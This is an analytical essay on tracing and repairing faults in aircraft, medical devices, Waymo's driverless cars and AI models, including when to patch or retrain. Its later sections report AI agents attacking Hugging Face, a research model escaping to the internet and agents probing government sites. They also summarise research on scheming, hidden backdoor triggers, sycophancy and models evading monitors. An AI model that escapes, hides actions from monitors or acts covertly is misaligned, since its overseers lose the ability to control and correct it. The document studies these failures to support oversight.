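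Leveson's method for investigating accidents, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), has five parts. Investigators collect the basic facts, draw the control structure, and ask why each controller's actions seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for flaws that affect the whole structure, such as poor communication or a weak safety culture, and recommend changes. In the flattery case, CAST would cover the reward signals, what the people who approved the release knew about their colleagues' doubts, and why good test scores outweighed those doubts.

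### Whether to look for a root cause

Leveson's *CAST Handbook* (2019) argues strongly against looking for a single root cause. Every cause has earlier causes, so an investigator has to stop somewhere, often at an event that is familiar, easy to fix or convenient to blame. The organisation then fixes that and feels safe, but the conditions that produced the accident go on to produce a different one. Hindsight makes this worse, since a decision that looks careless afterwards may have made sense given the information available at the time.

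The argument also applies to tracing an AI fault to the stage of development where it began. Suppose a developer traces sycophancy to a reward signal, removes the signal and closes the case. It won't have learned why its staff's doubts did not stop the release, and the next bad reward signal may get through the same way. Recording the missed check as well as the originating stage helps, but the developer can still stop too early, for instance by adding one test for sycophancy and investigating no further.

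When investigators list several causes without ranking them, someone still has to decide what to fix first. Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, in chronological order, not by importance. An airline can't act on nine factors at once, and without priorities each organisation can easily wait for the others to act. US law requires the NTSB to determine a "probable cause", partly to force it to reach a conclusion, although it may also list contributing factors.

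The two positions overlap. CAST also ends in recommendations, and the counterfactual test doesn't assume that a failure has only one cause. Investigators can map the whole system as Leveson wants, then rank the possible corrections by how much harm each would prevent and how soon. For the MAX, comparing two sensors came first because it could prevent the next crash whatever the pilots did. Reforming how the FAA delegates its work mattered too, but Congress did not pass a law on that until December 2020. There seems to be no evidence that organisations using CAST have fewer accidents afterwards than similar ones that look for a root cause.

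### Medical devices

US medical device manufacturers must have a procedure for *corrective and preventive action*, an internal routine that aviation investigations lack. When complaints or tests reveal a problem, the company has to investigate its cause, choose a remedy, and verify that the remedy works and doesn't harm the device in some other way. Corrective action stops a fault from recurring, and preventive action stops a possible fault from occurring. An AI developer could use the same steps for a bad reward signal. Verification would be the most valuable step, because companies often report a repair without measurements to show that it worked.

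Makers must also keep the kind of design history file that Raji and colleagues borrowed for their audit, and update its risk assessment as new risks become known.

After release, medical device manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions, usually within 30 days. If a device proves unsafe, the manufacturer normally recalls it voluntarily, though the FDA can order a recall in serious cases. A recall may mean removing the device from use, updating its software or correcting its instructions.

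Adverse-event reports are much less useful for AI than they sound. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. More than 98% of them concerned fewer than five devices. The other 800 or so devices probably went wrong more often than the reports suggest. A doctor who disagrees with an AI system's reading of a scan may see no injury to report, and a wrong reading that nobody notices produces no report.

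The reports that do arrive seldom explain the cause. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports about AI devices. They judged that 25.2% might involve the AI and that 34.5% contained too little information to tell. A patient whose blood-sugar monitor shows a wrong number can't tell from the number whether the cause is a worn sensor, a bad phone connection or a faulty prediction.

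*More than algorithms* (Lyell, Wang and colleagues, 2023) covers 266 safety events involving machine-learning medical devices. Of these, 82% involved problems with the data the device acquired, such as poor images. Only 7% involved mistakes in how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm. An audit of the model alone would have missed most problems of both kinds.

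*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found that 60 of 950 authorised AI devices had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices that makers had not tested on patients accounted for a disproportionate share, which suggests that better testing before release would have caught some of the faults. Publicly traded companies accounted for about half of the devices but more than 90% of the recalls. They may release devices too early, or they may sell more of them and look harder for faults, so recall counts are a poor way to rank safety.

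It is hard to show how much harm this regime prevents, since nobody knows how many injuries go unreported. In a serious failure of openness, the FDA for years let some manufacturers file summary reports outside its public database. Kaiser Health News revealed in 2019 that more than a million incidents had been reported this way since 2016, so doctors and researchers could not see them. The FDA then ended the programme and released the data.

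### The death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's safety driver was looking down at a phone, but the investigation looked beyond the driver's conduct.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) traced the crash much further back, to design decisions. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing the road. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside crossings. When the software registered an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid reacting to false alarms. Uber had also disabled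 the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The NTSB found that Uber had made these choices without a safety division or an adequate procedure for assessing risk. Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one without properly considering that a person alone might stop paying attention, and it rarely checked recordings of its drivers. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors.

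Uber later ran newer software on the car's recorded sensor data. That version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have begun braking more than four seconds before it. This is close to a counterfactual test, which investigators can rarely run after a plane crash. The new version would probably have avoided the crash, but Uber had changed many parts of the software by then, so the test doesn't show which change was responsible.

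Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The courts therefore dealt with the driver's active failure, and only the NTSB's report covers the latent conditions. The NTSB recommended compulsory safety self-assessments for companies that test self-driving cars, but could not require them.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its cars are physical products under an established recall regime, but their behaviour comes from software that the company keeps updating, so they are probably the closest comparison for an AI service. A recall is a formal declaration that a product has a safety defect. Waymo's cars don't have to return to a garage for a recall, because the company owns them and updates them itself.

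The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and publishes the companies' recall filings. The table summarises Waymo's recalls since 2025.

| Recall | Fault | Repair | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Cars hit gates and chains | New software, on all cars by December 2024 | Waymo reported a much lower risk but gave no later figures |
| December 2025 | Cars stopped for school buses, then drove on too soon | New software, on all cars by 17 November 2025 | Cars kept passing school buses |
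| April 2026 | Cars slowed but did not stop for floods on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars drive, pending a final repair | NHTSA demanded a description of the final repair |
| June 2026 | Cars drove into freeway construction zones | New software, on all cars by 29 June | At least 11 incidents in closed lanes in October and November |
| November 2026 | Cars entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, pending a final repair | Waymo is still working on the repair |
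| November 2026 | Cars did not stay stopped for police directing traffic | New software, finished on 6 November | Too early to judge |

The first of these shows that a recall can come months after the repair. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), NHTSA opened an inquiry in May 2024, and it and Waymo eventually identified 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo finished updating its 1,212 cars in December 2024 but did not decide on a recall until May 2025, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". The form's entry for the cause of the defect is "not reported".

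The school-bus filing explains the fault much better. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. The feature predated the release and had not caused this behaviour before, so the fault arose only from the interaction between the feature and the changed prediction software.

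The first known case came on 22 September. In October Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the number of cars passing buses and found the cause. NHTSA opened its own inquiry that month after an incident in Georgia. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, the agency judged that earlier cases were likely. On 30 October Waymo decided not to wait for its next regular release, and the new software reached all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. That is quick for the car industry, and the filing identifies the release, the mechanism and the repair more precisely than most AI companies' reports do.

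But Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses. On 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, complained of 19 incidents, five of them after Waymo told the district that the software was fixed, The Washington Times reported. Some of those five may have involved cars that did not yet have the update. In December Waymo said its repairs were sufficient and refused to suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

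One later case had a different cause. In preliminary findings, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus on 12 January. It then messaged a remote worker in Michigan to ask whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding.

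An investigator looking for a root cause could stop at the worker's mistake. One using CAST would also ask what the worker could see on the screen, how long the worker had to answer, and why a single answer was enough to send the car past an extended stop arm. The case also shows why incident counts can be misleading, since the same kind of incident can continue after its original cause is fixed. The November repair may have worked as Waymo described, even though parents in Austin would have seen little difference.

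NHTSA is now investigating whether the repair worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency opened a query into 2,895 cars because most of the known incidents had happened after the repair. The agency will also look for the causes of those later incidents. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and police don't see every violation. The first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation.

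### Repairs that did not last on the freeway

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed freeway ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, improved its information about closures and lifted the restrictions, but on 18 May seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes under construction. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards. New software addressed both, and Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

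There were 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, according to the new filing cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California's regulator called the freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, according to *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026).

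The June software may have had some effect. Waymo's fleet had grown, and nobody outside the company can tell whether the rate of incidents fell without knowing how many freeway miles the fleet drove in each period. The new cases may also have a different cause. But the software didn't reduce the risk enough for the regulator, and Waymo has now had to withdraw from freeways after two rounds of repairs.

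In the flood recall, Waymo instead began by restricting where and when its fleet could operate, on the same day a car drove into deep water. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists this as an interim remedy for 3,791 cars. A restriction works even when the fault hasn't been diagnosed, because it keeps cars off roads where they might make the mistake. But it leaves the fault in place, which is presumably why NHTSA told Waymo to file an amended report describing the actual remedy.

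Waymo's defence of its overall record has some merit. By the company's count, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In the January incident, five human drivers passed the same stopped bus. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the December recall. But a low average crash rate doesn't excuse a specific fault that the company could repair, and one software error, unlike one bad driver's habits, repeats across thousands of cars.

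The regime's main achievement is letting outsiders follow all of this. Companies must report certain crashes, so when a Waymo car struck a child in January 2026, NHTSA heard about it the same day and received a formal report five days later. Recall filings make dates and causes public, and the regulator can reopen a case when a repair fails. In-depth investigations are much slower. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, by which time Waymo will have replaced the software under investigation many times.

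### Independence and liability in financial audit

Investigators like the NTSB are rare and expensive, so some people want to model routine checks on financial audits. *AI Auditing: First Steps Towards the Effective Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Farley and Lansang, 2025) argues for compulsory AI audits by professional auditors who follow set standards under government oversight.

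The United States tightened oversight of financial auditors after audits failed. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, and approved accounts that turned out to be false. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit and created a board to inspect the auditors. Investors can also sue an auditor over a careless audit, which gives it a reason to refuse to approve accounts it doubts. But companies still choose and pay their own auditors, and EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for years before €1.9 billion was found to be missing in 2020. AI auditors who depend on a developer for access and future work have a similar conflict of interest, and they usually face neither inspections nor the risk of being sued.

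### What carries over to AI

AI developers have some advantages over these industries. A developer that has kept the weights and records can rerun a model as often as it likes with one detail changed, which air-crash investigators can't do with a crash. A developer can also update every copy of a hosted model within hours, faster than any airworthiness directive, though it can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

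The largest difference from AI is in how well engineers understand the parts. Aviation depends on *traceability*, the ability to link each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. Raji and colleagues point out that it is hard to trace where a large dataset came from or to interpret a model's weights, and harder still to connect either to a requirement. MCAS was a bad design, but engineers could read its rules, find the one about the sensor and change it. They can't correct a language model's flattery this way, because no one can find the rule that produces it.

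| Condition for tracing faults | Aircraft, medical devices and cars | AI systems | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts with known functions | Mostly, though learned driving software is an exception | True of serving code and system prompts, not of weights | Only outside the model; inside it, experiments have to replace inspection |
| Stable versions | Aircraft designs change slowly and with approval; Waymo's software changes often | Models, prompts and servers can change weekly | Partly, if developers keep every version and log which one gave each answer |
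| Reproducible failures | Recorders allow a reconstruction, and sensor data can go through new software | The same prompt can give different answers, but anyone with the weights can run it thousands of times | Yes, as a comparison of failure rates and not of single answers |
| Agreed standards | Limits on failure rates, traffic law, a device's intended use | Few agreed limits on how often a chatbot may mislead or flatter | Not yet, except for narrow uses such as reading X-rays |
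| Investigators' legal powers | The NTSB can compel evidence; regulators can ground aircraft and require recalls | Outside investigators have mostly worked with the developer's consent | Yes, if legislators grant the powers; nothing technical prevents it |
| Reports of near misses | Confidential, with some protection from penalties | Patchy duties and voluntary sharing | Yes, though automatic logs would have to cover faults that users don't notice |

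## When to patch, roll back or re-run the pipeline

A developer who has traced a chatbot's flattery to a reward signal still has to decide how much of the work to redo. They can suppress the flattery from outside the model, roll back to an older model, or retrain part of the model.

### Six repairs, from shallow to deep

| Repair | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
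| Change the system prompt | Much of the behaviour, in that product | The habit in the weights, which can reappear under other prompts | Minutes to write, longer to test |
| Filter outputs | Bad answers that a classifier recognises | Bad answers it misses | Extra computing on every reply, and some good answers blocked |
| Roll back | Everything the last update introduced | Faults older than the restored version | Hours of work, and the update's improvements |
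| Fine-tune further | The behaviour on prompts like the new training examples | Possibly the underlying tendency | Days, with some risk to other behaviour |
| Resume from an earlier checkpoint with corrected data or rewards | What the faulty stage taught | Faults from before the checkpoint | Every later stage again, often weeks |
| Train afresh | Faults from any stage the developer has corrected | Faults nobody has found in data that the developer reuses | Months, and by far the most computing power |

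The repair a fault needs depends on where it originated. Anthropic removed the line that limited the length of Claude Code's replies, and that fully repaired the fault, because the line was its source. OpenAI made an equally small edit when it instructed Codex not to mention goblins, but the habit of mentioning them was in the model's weights and stayed there.

A shallow repair can still greatly reduce harmful behavior. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure while it attempts hacking tasks. Running the model with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could cut the rate of compromises by a factor of more than 100. The result doesn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the software. The protection also works only where someone applies it, and OpenAI had not applied it to the tests in July.

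A rollback is a good choice in the first days because engineers don't need to diagnose the fault. They only have to know that it is newer than the version they restore. If they are wrong about its age, some of the fault remains, as it did when OpenAI restored an older version of GPT-4o that was also sycophantic.

Resuming training from a checkpoint saved before the model learned a bad habit avoids having to train the habit out of the faulty weights through further fine-tuning. Suppose bad examples entered a reinforcement learning run 60% of the way through. If the developer kept a checkpoint from before that point, they can go back to the most recent one, correct the examples, and repeat the remaining 40% of the run.

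The developer then also has to repeat every later stage, because those stages relied on the faulty model. The old test results apply only to the model that was replaced, and the system prompt may contain instructions that compensated for that model's quirks.

### When a re-run is worth its cost

The basic rule is to re-run the pipeline from the originating stage when the harm that a patch would leave, over the rest of the system's life, exceeds the cost of the re-run plus the risk of new faults. Let $h$ be the harm per month that remains after the patch, $T$ the number of months until a new model replaces this one, and $d$ the number of months that the re-run takes. The patch's remaining harm continues during the re-run, so a re-run can prevent harm only for the last $T-d$ months. With $C$ for the cost of the re-run and $R$ for the expected cost of any new faults it introduces, the developer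 should re-run if

$$h\,(T-d)>C+R.$$

Suppose a chatbot still flatters some users after its developer patches the prompt, and the developer values the remaining harm at $2 million a month. Repeating reinforcement learning and the later stages would take one month and cost $5 million. There is also a 10% chance that the new version has a fault costing $10 million, which adds $1 million to the expected cost. If the replacement model is ten months away, the re-run prevents nine months of harm, or $18 million, for $6 million, so it is worth doing. If the replacement is three months away, the re-run prevents only $4 million of harm, and the developer should keep the patch. The break-even point is four months, when the re-run would prevent $6 million of harm.

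Under the same rule, a patch is nearly always the better choice for a fault that originated in pretraining. If starting again costs $150 million and takes five months, it would be justified only if the model's replacement were nearly seven years away. Developers replace models much sooner than that, so in practice they correct a pretraining fault in the next model.

A re-run also helps only if the diagnosis is right. If the developer is just 50% sure that the reward signal caused the flattery, the expected benefit halves and the break-even point in the first example moves from four months to seven. This is a good reason to pay for a small ablation first.

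The least certain number in the calculation is $h$, since nobody knows the dollar value of the harm from a month of flattery. It is easier to work out how large the harm would have to be to justify a re-run. With three months left, the re-run is worthwhile if the harm exceeds $3 million a month. With ten months left, the threshold falls to about $670,000. A team that can't agree on an exact figure may still agree on whether the harm exceeds the threshold. If a fault could kill someone, many people would refuse to weigh the harm against money at all, and the developer should withdraw the feature while it decides.

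Users bear most of the harm, while the company pays for the re-run. If the company counted only a tenth of the harm to users, it would re-run the pipeline in the first example only if the replacement were more than 31 months away.

### Successors trained on the faulty model's outputs

So far the harm ends when the replacement arrives. If the developer trains the replacement on the old model's answers, the fault can outlive the model that had it. Let $q$ be the share of the monthly harm that the successor would inherit and $S$ the successor's life in months. The developer may also be able to keep the fault out of the successor's training data, at a cost $F$, and would choose whichever is cheaper. The rule becomes

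$$h\,(T-d)+\min(F,\;q\,h\,S)>C+R.$$

If the chatbot due for replacement in three months passes a quarter of its harm on to a successor that stays in use for a year, that adds $6 million to the original $4 million. The $10 million total exceeds the re-run's $6 million cost, so the re-run becomes worthwhile again. But if the developer can clean the successor's training data for $1 million, the total falls to $5 million, and the best plan is to patch the current model and clean the data.

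The extra term matters only if the successor has not yet learned from the bad answers. OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 when it found the reward that caused the goblins, so repairing the older model then would not have helped the new one.

Cleaning the data may also take more than deleting answers that mention goblins, because models can pass on a preference through text that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le et al., 2025) found that this hidden transfer generally failed when the model that wrote the text and the model trained on it started from different base models. A successor with its own pretraining is therefore probably at less risk from hidden transfer, though it can still copy any habit visible in the examples.

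### Whether shallow repairs last

The inequality treats the harm that remains after a patch as constant, but that harm could grow if the patch wears off. Experiments on fine-tuning suggest this is a real danger.

Further training can sharply reduce a fault in tests without eliminating it. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* describes training the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about rules against scheming before they act. In tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, but some rare, serious failures remained. The models may also have become better at recognising tests, which would exaggerate the improvement. Even if the 0.4% rate holds in real use, a million similar tasks would still produce about 4,000 covert actions.

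Later training can accidentally undo such a repair. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, took a version of Llama 2 that gave harmful answers to 0.3% of their test prompts. They fine-tuned it on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers with no harmful purpose, and the rate rose to 16.1%. A customer who adapts a repaired model to a new task could bring a fault back without knowing it had existed.

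*Unlearning*, or training a model to lose particular knowledge, has similar problems. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) applied existing methods to a set of facts, then retrained the model on some of them and tested it on the others, which can't be inferred from the first group. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

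Even a change in how a model is served can reverse unlearning. Engineers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. Unlearning tends to make small changes to the weights, and this rounding can erase them. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general usefulness. On average, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to four bits. A developer who tested the repair only before quantization would have missed much of the knowledge left in the model that users received.

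Training against a fault can also teach a model to hide it. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) describes a model trained to give a hostile response only when the prompt contained a trigger. The researchers then searched for other prompts that produced the response and trained the model not to give it. The response disappeared on those prompts, but the real trigger still worked almost every time, so an evaluator who didn't know the trigger would have thought the repair had succeeded.

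Repairs made during pretraining can last much longer than those made afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models repaired after pretraining. The models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt, so this repair would not protect a product with an unfiltered search tool.

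Most of these experiments concern dangerous knowledge or planted triggers, and the models are now old. They don't show how quickly a repair for flattery would wear off. A deep repair can also fail. Rosser and Lee retrained a model on filtered fine-tuning data, and most of its natural behaviours persisted. A deep repair lasts only if the developer has corrected the stage that caused the fault.

### Retraining schedules for predictive models

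Retraining a predictive model usually takes few resources, so its developers ask how often to do it. Most models need it eventually. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues tested four common types of model on 32 datasets from areas such as health care and finance, and found that performance degraded over time in 91% of cases.

The simplest policy is to retrain on fixed dates. Suppose each retraining costs $C$, and the monthly loss from using an outdated model starts at zero and grows by $a$ every month. If the developer retrains every $\tau$ months, the average monthly cost is

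$$\frac{C}{\tau}+\frac{a\tau}{2},$$

which is lowest when $\tau=\sqrt{2C/a}$. If retraining costs $20,000 and the monthly loss grows by $10,000 each month, the best interval is two months, at an average cost of $20,000 a month. Retraining every month would cost $25,000 and retraining every three months about $21,700. A moderate error in the schedule therefore costs little, as long as the losses really do grow steadily.

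One policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule, but models often don't degrade at a steady rate. A model may work well for a year and then fail within a week when the law changes. A second policy is to retrain whenever a drift test raises an alarm, which saves money when little is changing. But drift tests on inputs also respond to harmless changes, and they miss changes in the correct answers.

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes retraining when the estimated cost of the old model's mistakes on the questions people are currently asking exceeds the cost of a new model. This method was more accurate than retraining on drift alarms and retrained less often. To use it, a developer has to put a price on a mistake, which is easier for a lender than for the maker of a chatbot.

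Retraining can also make a model worse. If a broken upstream table caused the alarm, the retrained model learns from the broken data, and the fault becomes harder to see because the predictions now match the faulty inputs. Engineers should therefore trace the cause of an alarm before letting it trigger retraining.

A successful model can spoil its own future training data too. Suppose a hospital model warns that a patient is likely to die, doctors act on the warning, and the patient lives. The records now show a patient who had the danger signs and survived. A model retrained on enough such records learns that those signs are harmless. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023) simulated this with intensive-care records from two US hospital systems in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*. After one retraining, the model's specificity fell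 by 9% to 39%, depending on how often doctors acted on its warnings and how well their treatment worked. Hospitals can reduce the problem by recording which patients were treated because of a warning, so that developers can account for it.

### Rules that make a repair a legal question

Companies in regulated fields can't always choose the repair that costs least. In the US, the maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review before a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement would discourage regular retraining, so in 2022 Congress allowed *predetermined change control plans*, which the FDA approves together with the device.

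FDA guidance from December 2024 describes a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker of a medical device lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without another application, provided it follows the plan and each change passes the agreed tests. For example, the maker of a hip-fracture detector might get approval to adjust the cut-off score for each hospital within a stated range, as long as the detector still caught at least 95% of fractures in a local test. The plan would not cover extending the detector to wrist fractures.

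These plans define a successful repair before anyone is under pressure to declare one. They are less useful for faults nobody has imagined, because a maker can't describe in advance how it will correct them.

Similarly, the EU AI Act requires providers to put a high-risk system through a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. If another company makes such a change, it takes on the provider's legal duties.

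Under both regimes, whether a change needs new approval depends mainly on its effect and whether the maker planned it, rather than on how extensive it is. A full retraining that follows the agreed plan may need no new approval, while a few new lines in a system prompt could need it if they gave the product a different purpose. For general-purpose models, however, the European Commission uses the extent of the change as a guide. Under its 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

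The Act may also discourage some deep repairs. A high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly. A provider with an old, mediocre system could decide that a series of small patches is legally safer than the redesign the system needs.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

Developers can also stop training when they find a fault. This is often the easiest time to correct one, because there are no later stages to repeat and no users waiting for a replacement. OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in 2026.

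OpenAI's first pause stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the July attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. In August, OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold.

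OpenAI mostly redid the environment around the models. It isolated the computers that run code written by models, cut more of them off from the internet, and reviewed paused work item by item before letting it resume. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause a run if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

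OpenAI also corrected part of the training by adding graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so that cheating is no longer the only way to score on an impossible task. These corrections went into later models. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. This makes sense under the re-run rule, because a model that was never meant for the public has no remaining service life to protect.

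OpenAI required more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs and tests before starting the largest run. It didn't specify in its announcement how much would be enough.

The second pause came in late September. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it was triggered by a research model that used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Parekh (2026), citing Fortune in *AI*, adds that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape on 20 September within 15 minutes, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the training by hand. In August, OpenAI had set a response time of 30 minutes for serious alerts.

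OpenAI announced a pause in training its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed.

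Anthropic paused more selectively, stopping the riskier reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Most have resumed with a new classifier that monitors for escape attempts, but some cannot resume until a person reviews them. Anthropic modified the classifier so that training would not reward models for evading it. This precaution is sensible because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid detection.

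Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that both companies named their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. She quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, who wants "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. His criticism applies best to the conditions for resuming, because each company had lost money by pausing and also decided when it was safe to start again.

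### Verifying a repair

To verify a repair, the developer first has to reproduce the fault on the old version and measure how often it occurs. Without that rate, a clean result on the new version could mean that the test never triggers the fault.

The second step is to run the same test on the new version. Suppose the old version fails on 2% of the test prompts. If the repair did nothing, the chance of 150 clean answers in a row would be $0.98^{150}$, or about 5%, so 150 clean answers are fairly good evidence that the failure rate fell. To show that it fell at least tenfold, to 0.2% or less, the developer needs about 1,500 clean answers. The test should use prompts that nobody used while designing the repair.

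OpenAI's check on its improved monitoring falls short of this last standard. OpenAI reports that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But its investigators had improved the monitor's ability to catch the kinds of behaviour seen in that incident, so the result probably overstates how well the monitor works. The September escape was a better test because it was new.

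The durability experiments suggest that the developer should also test the exact version users will receive, after any quantization, and repeat the test without the system prompt to see whether the fault is still in the weights. If customers can fine-tune the model, the developer should fine-tune a copy on harmless data and test that.

The third step is to look for *regressions*, things that worked before the repair and no longer do. Reward shaping made Olmo 3 safer, but it also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. If a developer compares the two versions on 200 tests at the usual 5% significance level, about ten will show a difference by chance. Repeating the tests that showed a difference, with fresh prompts, will separate most of the real regressions from the false ones. The tests should cover much more than the original fault. Recertification of the 737 MAX, for example,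 uncovered problems unrelated to MCAS.

Ideally, someone other than the repair team should verify the fix. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. In October, Reuters reported that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.
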